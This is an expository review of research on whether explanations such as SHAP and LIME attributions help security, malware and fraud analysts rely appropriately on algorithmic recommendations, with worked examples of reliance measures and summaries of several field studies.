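# Whether explanations let analysts act on algorithmic recommendations, and how explanation design affects reliance

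## Analysts, recommendations, explanations and how reliance is measured

An algorithmic recommendation is a computer system's output that suggests a judgement or action on a particular case, such as a label, a risk score, an alert or a drafted conclusion. Analysts in intelligence, cybersecurity, fraud detection and public services regularly receive such recommendations, often with an explanation, which is information meant to show why the system produced that output. "Analyst" here means any professional who judges cases from evidence and must justify the judgement to others. Two groups of researchers study whether explanations help analysts. Computer scientists design explanation methods and prove results about them, while experimental researchers show people explanations and measure their decisions. Both groups use words such as "trust" loosely, so this section defines its terms using one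 example.

A security analyst receives a file that a malware classifier has labelled "malicious, 0.91", and must either escalate the alert or close it. This is entry-level work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks. For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 people in such centres and interviewed 24. The paper describes three tiers of staff: triage analysts validate alerts, assess severity and escalate; incident responders investigate and connect events; and threat hunters search for intrusions on their own initiative and refine the detection rules.

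To act on the 0.91, the analyst has to judge whether the file is malicious, choose a step, and write down reasons that a colleague or an auditor could follow later. Believing that the file is probably malicious is reason enough to isolate an intern's laptop, but perhaps not to take a payment server offline. The score alone is nearly useless as a written reason, since it only repeats the recommendation. She needs verification, which means checking a recommendation against evidence other than the system's own claims. She might run the file on an isolated machine, or ask the laptop's owner where it came from.

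In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) write that analysts need to know why a classifier flagged a file when they triage an alert, justify a quarantine or audit a model before deployment. An explanation could in principle help with all of these tasks. But the question of why a file was flagged has several answers, and designers have built a different kind of explanation for each.

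### One file, seven explanations

The entries below are invented, and all of them concern the same file.

| Kind of explanation | What the analyst might see beside "malicious, 0.91" |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | High byte entropy +0.50; imported functions that write into other programs' memory +0.27; no digital signature +0.12 |
| Similar examples | The five training files most like this one, four of them malicious |
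| Counterfactual explanation | With a valid signature and without the memory-writing functions, the score would have been 0.38, below the alert threshold |
| Rule | High entropy, memory-writing functions and no signature: malicious |
| Rationale | "The file appears to be packed and to inject code into another process, which is typical of malware loaders." |
| Confidence figure | Of past files that scored about 0.91, 91% turned out to be malicious |
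| System documentation | Training files date from 2018 to 2024; one false alarm per 1,000 clean files; no tests on software written in-house |

(Byte entropy measures how random a file's contents look. It runs high when somebody has compressed or encrypted the program, which malware writers do to hide code and honest developers do to save space.)

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, treats attribution as one narrow problem within explanation, which also includes examples, counterfactuals and rules. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the recommendation. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (2024) describes counterfactuals for malware as the minimal changes that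 would alter the verdict, and recommends them for analysing threats and defending classifiers against evasion. They are useful against evasion because they show changes a malware author might try.

A rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences, now usually written by a language model. It reads most like something an analyst could paste into a case file, which is part of the danger. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports from earlier experiments that readers of long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. A confidence figure gives no reasons, but *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes from earlier research that it may help people decide when to follow a system.

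Documentation differs from the other six because it concerns the system rather than the file. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. An analyst reviewing one alert needs that prediction to be right, but she can hardly judge it without knowing something about the model. Documentation is also the natural place for provenance, the record of where data came from, who handled it and how it changed before it reached the output.

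### How SHAP and LIME arrive at their numbers

Attribution is the usual form of explanation in malware detection, and the usual method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from a part of game theory that divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the file's features and the payoff is its score. SHAP writes the score as a sum:

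f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ

0.91 = 0.02 + 0.50 + 0.27 + 0.12

The base value φ₀ is the average score over a background collection of files, which is the best guess for a file one knows nothing about. Each φᵢ is one feature's contribution.

To find the contributions, imagine revealing the file's features one at a time and noting how the expected score moves. The order makes a difference, because features interact. Suppose that revealing the high entropy first lifts the expected score from 0.02 to 0.42, a gain of 0.40, whereas revealing it after the memory-writing functions lifts the score from 0.19 to 0.79, a gain of 0.60. Entropy comes before the functions in half of all possible orders and after them in the other half, so its contribution is the average, 0.50. The functions gain 0.17 when they come before entropy and 0.37 when they come after, which averages 0.27. The missing signature adds 0.12 wherever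 it falls. In general form,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, S runs over every subset that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected score when one knows only the features in S. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of representing missing features, SHAP is the only additive attribution method with three properties. The contributions sum to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature absent from the case gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature matters more, that feature's contribution does not fall (consistency). The number of feature subsets to evaluate doubles with each added feature, so in practice software approximates the contributions or exploits the model's structure. *Consistent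 Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) adapted SHAP to models that combine many decision trees, a common design for malware detectors.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a prediction by testing altered copies of the case. It describes the case as a list of components that are present or absent, makes many copies with random components switched off, and has the classifier score each one. Copies closer to the original get more weight, given by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Using these weights, LIME fits a simple linear model to the scores, with a limit on the number of components, and presents the coefficients as the explanation. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction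 and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

Their best argument for LIME comes from a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A handful of explanations exposed this problem, which could not have been found from the classifier's 94% accuracy on held-out posts, a score most people would find reassuring. This remains a sound reason to want attributions when auditing a model.

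LIME's coefficients also fit Lundberg and Lee's additive form, but they need not add up to the model's exact output. They also depend on random sampling. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to sampling noise, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations, including sampling, and described them as too important to overlook. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that one may fit LIME's linear model either to probabilities or to log-odds, where a score of 0.91 becomes 2.31. A "+0.50" on an analyst's screen means quite different things on the two scales. Log-odds are mathematically tidier, but they take the coefficients further from the probability on which she will act.

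### What the sum leaves open

Now suppose the file is the company's own installer. A developer compressed it to save space, it patches other programs by design, and nobody signed it. The classifier still gives it a score of 0.91, and SHAP still splits that score into 0.02, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12, which sum exactly to 0.91. The attribution accounts for the score whether or not the score is right, so the analyst needs other information to learn that this is a false alarm.

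The numbers also do not show what caused anything. An investigator wants to know how the file reached the laptop and who put it there, and the numbers do not contain that information. They do not even reliably predict how the score would respond to a change in the file. Subtracting the 0.27 and the 0.12 from 0.91 leaves 0.52, but the counterfactual explanation in the table above, which comes from scoring an altered file, gives 0.38. The two results can differ because attributions average over many orders, while a counterfactual describes one particular change. Sarpong and Commey call confusing attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes work.

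Mohseni and colleagues show that the attribution may not even identify the features on which the classifier relied. The problem arises from how SHAP treats a "missing" feature. Interventional SHAP replaces it with values from other files, so the classifier has to score hybrids, such as a program with the entropy of encrypted code and the readable text of ordinary code. No such program exists, and the classifier was never trained to score one. Conditional SHAP uses only combinations that occur in the data, but it shifts some credit from features the classifier uses to features that are merely correlated with them.

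Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose the missing signature has a SHAP value of 0.12 and is independent of the other features. Someone then adds a column to the data for the size of the file's signature block, which is zero exactly when there is no signature. Conditional SHAP would give each of the two columns 0.06, even though the classifier doesn't use the new one. With m such equivalent columns, each would get 0.12/m. The analyst would see the signature's value shrink although neither the classifier nor the file had changed.

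Conditional SHAP can also credit an unused feature that is only loosely associated with a used one. Suppose a classifier reads only entropy, and a text string in the file is correlated with entropy. Conditional SHAP credits the string with half the difference between the average score of files that contain it and the average score of all files. If those averages are 0.30 and 0.10, the string gets +0.10. In another collection, where files with the string average 0.04 and all files again average 0.10, it gets −0.03. The same unused feature therefore counts as evidence that a file is malicious in one dataset and benign in the other. Mohseni and colleagues tested the dilution on real detectors by adding redundant features to EMBER-2018, a standard malware dataset. Credit moved away from the features in use, close to the predicted 1/m, while detection performance did not change.

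Explanation methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. *SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods for security, found that LIME, SHAP and a third method ranked the features of one PDF malware classifier very differently. The researchers also showed the results to an expert with more than ten years' experience, who found some of SHAP's features interesting, including one named "author_dot" that they had never thought of as a sign of malware. The feature could as easily have been a quirk of the training files as a real discovery, and the expert could not tell which from the ranking alone.

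Attributions are still useful. Mohseni and colleagues would keep SHAP as a limited diagnostic, provided that its users state which data distribution it assumes and check the result against knowledge of malware. For the analyst with the open alert, "+0.27 for memory-writing functions" is a fair suggestion about where to look next, but a weak reason to put on record.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

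Researchers use different tools to measure whether an explanation changes what the analyst does and whether it is faithful to the classifier. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance as behaviour, meaning that the person follows the recommendation when making the decision. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. A person can trust without relying, or rely without trusting. For example, a customer may distrust her bank adviser but still take his suggestion because she thinks it is the best available, or trust him in general but turn down this suggestion.

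A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on a system correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425), and explained about 18% of the variation. People who used the system's explanations to decide reported relying on the system more, while people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These correlations don't show which came first, but they suggest that reading an explanation and checking the evidence may be different activities.

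Over-reliance is following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance is following recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, which may be impossible. Schemmer and colleagues observe that if a system's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the system. Judging case by case helps only if at least some of the errors are systematic. A malware analyst might know, for example, that a classifier always overreacts to her organization's own installers.

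Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being correct. The classifier is well calibrated at 0.91 if about 91 of every 100 files with that score are malicious, and an analyst is well calibrated at 70% if she is right on 70% of the files she says she is 70% sure about. Self-confidence is how sure she is of her own judgement, apart from her confidence in the system. Schemmer and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate their confidence in their own decision on a seven-point scale, before and after they saw the advice.

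### Counting reliance in 100 files

Schemmer and colleagues have each participant decide a case alone, see the recommendation, and decide again. They exclude cases where the participant's first decision matched the recommendation, because the final decision cannot show whether the participant relied on the system or on their own judgment. They then calculate two shares from the remaining cases.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong and the system right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
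- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right and the system wrong, the share in which the person held to the right answer.

Suppose our analyst judges 100 files as malicious or clean. She and the classifier both get 60 right and both get 10 wrong. Only the classifier is right on 20 files, and only she is right on the other 10. When she sees recommendations without explanations, she corrects her answer on 14 of the 20 files that only the classifier got right, and keeps her answer on 4 of the 10 that only she got right. Her final accuracy is 60 + 14 + 4 = 78%, which is better than the 70% she would score alone but worse than the 80% she would score by copying the classifier every time.

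If an explanation makes all the recommendations more persuasive, including the bad ones, she corrects 18 of the 20 and keeps her answer on 1 of the 10, which gives 60 + 18 + 1 = 79%. The table adds some measures that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and other experiments report.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the classifier | 90 of 100 (90%) | 97 of 100 (97%) |
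| Switches to the classifier's answer after initial disagreement | 20 of 30 (67%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| RAIR | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| RSR | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Correct decisions after initial disagreement | 18 of 30 (60%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 79% |

With the explanation, the analyst switches to the classifier's recommendation in 90% of disputes, but she gets only one more file in a hundred right. A designer who measured only switching would judge the explanation a great success. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of language-model advice, divides the rate at which people follow correct advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that they follow both equally often. Without the explanation, the analyst's ratio is 0.70/0.60, or about 1.17, so she distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones only weakly.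 With it, the ratio is 0.90/0.90, or 1, so she no longer distinguishes them at all. Her accuracy still rises because the classifier is right in two out of three disputes and she now follows it more often.

For these 100 files, final accuracy = 0.60 + 0.20 × RAIR + 0.10 × RSR. The analyst can reach at most 90%, and to beat the classifier's 80% she needs an RSR greater than 2 × (1 − RAIR). If she corrects 14 of her 20 mistakes, she must keep her own answer on more than 6 of the 10 files where she alone is right. Schemmer and colleagues set the same threshold for appropriate reliance, requiring the person with the system to outperform both the person alone and the system alone. Our analyst doesn't meet it with or without the explanation.

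The arithmetic assumes that she keeps her answers on the 70 files where she and the classifier agreed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) supports this assumption. In its experiment, 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, and when the system agreed with their first choice, they changed it in only 0.68% of cases. But the assumption leaves out a possible benefit. If an explanation were so obviously bad that it made the analyst doubt her answer on one of the 10 files they both had wrong, neither RAIR nor RSR would count that benefit.

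Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the two shares of Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten used an older scheme that compares the final decision with the advice and ignores what the person thought beforehand, and two measured how far the system had swayed people for better or worse. On the older count, which includes the 10 mistakes our analyst shared with the classifier, the analyst's over-reliance rises from 16 of the classifier's 20 errors (80%) to 19 of 20 (95%). On the count of Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves those mistakes out, it rises from 6 of 10 (60%) to 9 of 10 (90%). Comparing over-reliance rates between studies therefore requires checking which cases each one counted.

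Real experiments sometimes produce results like the invented one. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 online participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, half of whom saw influential words highlighted by LIME. The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, well within chance. This suggests that the highlighting helped people accept good advice without accepting more bad advice, but final accuracy was only 53.9% without highlighting and 56.3% with it, and neither group did significantly better than people deciding alone. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the system was right on exactly half of them, though its normal accuracy was 86%. This gives a clear view of both kinds of error, but it made the system far less accurate than any that would be deployed.

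*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) is closer to the 100 files. Explanations that included similar examples raised RAIR by 0.3 to 32.9% compared with feature attributions, but lowered RSR by 1.0 to 24.6% compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) suggests that this pattern persists with written explanations, which raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke the recommendation down by type of data. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

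It is uncertain how far these figures apply to working analysts. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay participants and seven used a simulated system. Twenty experiments asked participants for a decision before showing them the advice. Calculating the two shares requires this initial decision, but asking for it may change how people treat the advice.

The measures also require a known right answer. A malware analyst can usually get one eventually by running the file and watching what it does, but intelligence analysts often cannot. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, separates puzzles, which new information can solve, from mysteries, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years' time. Dstl's staff ran controlled experiments to measure whether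 AI helped analysts, and found them less useful than they had hoped, partly because one rarely learns what would have happened after a different decision. RAIR and RSR cannot be computed for a mystery of that kind, because nobody can tell whether the analyst or the AI was right.

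## What happened when explanations were put into analysts' tools

The experiments described so far mostly tested lay people on short tasks. Working analysts have a queue of cases, several other tools open and habits of their own. A few research teams have added explanations to the tools these analysts use, and on the whole the explanations helped less than the teams had expected.

### A SHAP display in a live security team

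*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, tried to help a working team of 11 incident responders. A classifier already labelled PDF files and macros (small programs embedded in documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain, and the analysts saw its label alongside other data about the alert. The researchers added a display built with TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models. It listed the ten features that had influenced the classifier most, with red bars for features that pointed towards malware and green bars for those that pointed away from it. The analysts had to identify malicious files and write down why they were malicious, so the researchers expected the display to save time and supply some of the reasons.

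The researchers logged clicks and cursor movements in the background for 36 days before the new display arrived and 43 days after. In the first period, analysts had an older explanation view with a less readable layout, so the study compares two displays and has no period without explanations. Over the 79 days, the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts. Analysts promoted 17 of them to "events", which are cases for deeper investigation.

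| | 36 days before | 43 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which an analyst opened the explanation | 2 (22%) | 2 (25%) |
| Analyst agreed with the classifier | 9 | 6 |
| Analyst disagreed | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier was uncertain | 0 | 1 |
| Average time open, events with an opened explanation | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

The 724 minutes come from two events, one of which stayed open for about a day. The researchers also sent all 11 analysts a 16-question survey about trust and satisfaction, but only one answered. An earlier account of the deployment, *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (2021), says in its abstract that the tools increased trust. One survey response can't support that claim, and the 2022 abstract says only that the designers intended the tools to increase trust.

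Seventeen events are too few to show much about the new display. An exact 95% confidence interval for the share of events in which analysts open the explanation runs from about 3% to 60% for the first period and from about 3% to 65% for the second, so the new display could have doubled or halved the rate undetected. The paper also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that nobody promoted, although an explanation might be most useful for dismissing an alert quickly. The log records whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. In the one event where an analyst disagreed, nobody had opened the explanation.

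The researchers concluded that they had started from a "false premise", that understanding the classifier's reasoning would help analysts sort alerts. Analysts' triage routines did not include checking why a particular detector had fired. The classifier was one of several detectors, which often contradicted each other. Other software had already blocked the obvious malware, so the files that reached analysts were the hard ones. An analyst who understood one detector's reasoning would still have had to resolve its disagreement with the others. It was quicker to look at the file itself, or at data views that the team had developed from analysts' feedback. Running the same manual checks regardless of what had raised the alert also kept the work consistent.

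The display was also inconveniently placed. Analysts recorded their conclusions in an incident-tracking system, while the explanation was in a folded menu in a separate file-scanning program. Some analysts missed the researchers' one-day training session and later gave that as their reason for not using the display. The log gives some reason to doubt that these ordinary software problems explain the whole result. Only one of the eight later events was logged as one in which nobody opened the scanning program. In five others, the analysts were apparently a click or two away from the explanation and didn't open it. Nyre-Yu and colleagues add that these analysts already trusted the classifier, so a display meant to overcome their scepticism had little scepticism to overcome.

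### People who wanted to know why

The organisation's model maintainers, who train the classifier and monitor its performance, did want the explanations. Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three of them for an hour each. Maintainers look for wrong predictions, work out whether each file was really malicious, and decide whether to add it to the training data. The reason behind a score matters a great deal for this work because it may reveal a feature that misleads the classifier or one that nobody has thought to include.

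All three said that the display lacked a confidence figure, which made it hard to judge a prediction critically. They also complained that it showed only ten features out of hundreds, so the bars did not add up to the score and a reader couldn't tell how close a file was to the threshold. Some feature names, such as "pdf text keyword view", meant little to anyone who hadn't built the model. The display also didn't link a feature to the part of the PDF that had triggered it, so an analyst who wanted to check had to open the file separately and search it.

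The interviews also revealed what the paper calls a paradox of trust. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to go along with the model. If the maintainer then uses those decisions to label new training files, the classifier could be trained on some of its own mistakes as if they were correct. Three interviews in one organisation cannot show how often that happens.

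MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, had a similar experience with a different tool. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that predicts whether Python files contain machine-learning code, to help analysts decide which software needs more testing. The team used both SHAP and LIME to highlight the words that supported or opposed each prediction, hoping that two methods would be more robust than one. But SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for the prediction while LIME marked it as strong evidence against it, which confused users. Some users also expected the highlighting to retrain the model and correct its mistakes automatically.

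Suh and colleagues hadn't yet run a formal evaluation. They report impressions from demonstrations to sponsors and to people resembling the intended analysts. One favourable impression was that users liked having any explanation at all. The highlighting also prompted one user to ask whether the model should be using words like "def" and "print", which appear in almost all Python code. That is a good question for whoever maintains the model, and it might lead to a better classifier, but the analyst still has to decide whether the current file needs testing.

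Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023). The practitioners wanted explanations to help them judge whether the model had learned sensible patterns and whether a given alert was real. They also wanted to understand what the intruder was doing and what to look out for next time. Only two of the 18 were security analysts, and seven were managers, so the interviews are better evidence of what the industry thinks analysts need than of what analysts do.

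One participant described a simple way to check an alert using its explanation. If the reasons are the ones an expert would expect, the model is right, and if they aren't, the alert is probably false. This check catches a classifier that relies on words like "def", but it fails on the company installer that scored 0.91, because experts expect high entropy and memory-writing functions in malware.

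### Fraud analysts on real transactions

The Sandia log records whether analysts opened an explanation, but it cannot show whether reading one would have improved their decisions. Two experiments with professional fraud analysts come closer to answering that, because the explanation appeared on screen with each case. Both used past transactions from a large online retailer. A model scored each purchase from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The retailer's system automatically approved purchases scoring below 500, about 82% of the total, and declined those above 617. Analysts reviewed the ones in between, where the model was least certain.

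In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three analysts review 1,300 of these purchases in stages. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data and score with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree-based models. Each explanation listed six features in red or green. Half of the purchases were fraudulent by design, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

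Showing the score cut the average decision time from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds, but accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points, though none of these gains was statistically significant and accuracy stayed below its level with the data alone. This could be weak evidence that explanations partly offset the loss of accuracy caused by the score.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test under more realistic conditions, and the repair did not recur. The same three analysts reviewed purchases they hadn't seen before. Fraud now made up 15% of the cases, the real rate among purchases that reach an analyst. The analysts could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 purchases. Two conditions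 used placebo explanations, one listing features picked at random and the other listing plainly irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the transaction's time stamp.

| What the analysts saw | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2022 | Accuracy, 2022 | Regret, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 59.5 s | 62.0% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 44.6 s | 51.0% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 8.9% |
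| With SHAP | 45.7 s | 59.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 43.0 s | 56.5% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 50.3 s | 58.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 9.7% |

The last column is the measure that the researchers considered most important. It estimates the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. They assumed that a completed honest sale is worth its price plus three times that price in later purchases, or 4 in total. Blocking an honest sale has a one-in-two chance of losing that sale and a one-in-ten chance of losing the later purchases, which comes to 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 of the price. Approving a fraud costs three times the price. So

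regret = (0.8 × value of honest sales blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest sales)

If an analyst approves 100 purchases of equal value and 15 are fraudulent, her accuracy is 85%, higher than any accuracy in the table. Her regret, for which higher is worse, is (3 × 15) / (4 × 85), or 13.2%, also higher than any in the table. The two measures conflicted on a smaller scale with LIME, which gave analysts the best accuracy and the worst regret, because they approved more purchases and caught 38.7% of the frauds, compared with 49.3% when they saw the score alone.

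The score clearly made analysts faster, saving 28 seconds per purchase. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in the escalation rate from 5.9% to 2.2%, because the researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes. Adding SHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations then slowed the analysts by 14 to 16 seconds per purchase, and no explanation significantly improved accuracy or regret.

The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. The analysts noticed that something was wrong with the placebos. They rated the information as much poorer and felt no surer than they had with the score alone, but their decisions hardly changed. Most likely, the analysts were not basing their decisions on the explanations, whether good or bad. With real explanations, they said they were sure of their answer more often (27% to 36% of the time, compared with 24% for the score alone), but they escalated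 no fewer cases.

The experiment included all the available analysts, but there were only three. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos at the end. Analysts may therefore have taken longer with SHAP partly because explanations were new to them, and the researchers suspect that they gradually got better at ignoring explanations. Each condition had about 75 frauds, and the drop in detection under LIME amounts to about eight cases, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, but it is good evidence against a large benefit on this task.

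The two studies disagree about whether the score reduces accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts in the first study expected the usual low rate of fraud, so an artificial rate of 50% would have misled them. Neither study found that adding an explanation to the score produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy.

Afterwards, the three analysts described using the explanations differently. One used them as pointers to parts of the data worth a second look. Another stopped reading them when they didn't make sense, and worked faster. The third checked them against the data, which took longer. All three suggested improvements. They wanted reasons they could easily check against the rest of the transaction or compare with how their team usually decides, and they wanted to know how accurate earlier explanations had been. One asked for all the important information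 in a single window.

### Why this score, and what happened

Larger surveys also find that analysts want explanations. Rastogi and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed staff in security operations centres, report in their abstract that participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That would be worrying, because over-reliance might begin this way, but the interviews offer little support for it. One analyst said that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time, and that people would learn from experience when it was wrong. The analyst was describing a hypothetical tool and assumed that analysts find out about their mistakes. The paper also reports that explanations tailored to the analyst cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes in a simulated test, but it doesn't describe how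 the test was run or who took part, so the figure deserves little weight.

The interviews are more informative about what analysts mean by an explanation. During triage they wanted a short summary of the incident, known signs of attack and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions. One manager, shown a confidence figure, wanted to know which logs or past incidents lay behind it. Another participant complained that a popular detection product knew nothing about the organisation it was protecting. Several wanted to see how one alert connected to others, because a phishing email followed by a new administrator account is a very different matter from either alone. (Senior threat hunters did want to see inside the model, so the answer depends partly on role.)

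The word "explanation" therefore covers answers to different questions. A feature attribution shows why a model gave a particular score, but the analyst is asking what happened and what she should do. In the malware example, she wants to know whether the file ran, what it connected to, and whether she can isolate the machine without stopping payments.

Better attribution methods wouldn't close this gap, because an attribution can include only what the model received as input. If the classifier receives only the file, even a perfectly faithful explanation cannot include the fact that a developer in the next building compiled it this morning. That fact would settle the case, and the analyst has to get it from somewhere else.

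Sometimes the two questions have the same answer. One analyst told Rastogi and colleagues that quickly seeing why the system had flagged something, such as a known malicious domain, boosted their confidence considerably. "This email links to a known malicious domain" and "high byte entropy" both explain a score, but the first also gives the analyst a fact to look up and act on, while the second leaves most of the investigation still to do. An attribution is more likely to help when its features are things an analyst would have checked anyway.

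This gap fits most of the results above. It would explain why Sandia's maintainers wanted a display that its incident responders ignored, and why the fraud analysts decided about as well with irrelevant features as with real ones. The explanation could be tested, because if it is right, analysts should make much more use of a tool that answers their own question, even if the tool shows nothing about how a model works inside.

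### A companion that gathers evidence

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built something close to that. During the study, which lasted about 14 months, two doctoral students joined a university's security operations centre as entry-level analysts and worked regular shifts. They found that analysts spent most of their time on an alert copying details from one system to another, and a small fraction of it making the final judgement. An analyst would look up an outside address in several reputation services, search the logs for the machine that had contacted it, identify that device, and trace it to a person.

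The students built a "companion", a language model that can call other software, to do these lookups. It reads a ticket (the record of an alert), runs the searches and drafts a report in the centre's usual format, with an assessment, a recommended action and the evidence. It has read-only access to the centre's systems. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months, and the researchers compared its drafts with the reports analysts filed on 108 tickets. Six analysts took part, but three of them accounted for 100 of the tickets.

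At first the analysts barely used the companion. Its summaries of its searches were correct, but they were only text, which a language model can make up. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand, which defeated the purpose. The analysts said they always attached screenshots from the original services to their own reports, so the researchers had the software capture an image of each page it consulted. The language model handled only text and could not have produced the images, so an analyst could check a result at a glance.

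In the four weeks before this change, analysts had used the companion on three tickets. They used it on the other 105 in the following nine weeks, and kept at least some of its screenshots in 95 of those. It is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the screenshots, because only three tickets came before the change and the analysts were also getting used to the tool. The researchers did notice an obvious change in attitude at the time. Screenshots let analysts verify a claim without repeating the work, though they don't show how the model reasoned.

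In the filed reports, the analysts kept all or some of the draft text in 98 tickets (91%). They agreed with the companion's verdict in 72 (67%) and kept its recommended action in 74 (69%). In the other 34, they deleted the action and recommended none. They never added a stronger action than the companion had proposed.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Recommendation kept | Recommendation deleted |
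|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Analysts who deleted the recommendation from the draft made the decision themselves but accepted the evidence, keeping nearly all of the remaining text. Median word overlap between the draft and the filed report was 94.2% for these analysts and 97.2% for those who kept the recommendation.

Their reasons often came from local knowledge. Of the 40 alerts that the companion labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign, and 15 of those involved a tool that makes a program on one's own computer reachable from the internet. This might well be suspicious on a company network, but university students do it all the time. The analysts knew this, but none of the companion's sources contained it. In seven cases the companion labelled an alert "malicious" and the analyst labelled it "benign". Banstola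 and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the companion, and the rest matters of judgement. In four of them the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the question was whether a failed attack still counts as a malicious event.

The analysts also deleted the companion's expressions of uncertainty in 26 tickets. This may be sensible when the analyst has information the software lacks, and a person who signs a report may prefer one that is easier to defend. But later readers of the file will see more confidence than the companion's evidence supported.

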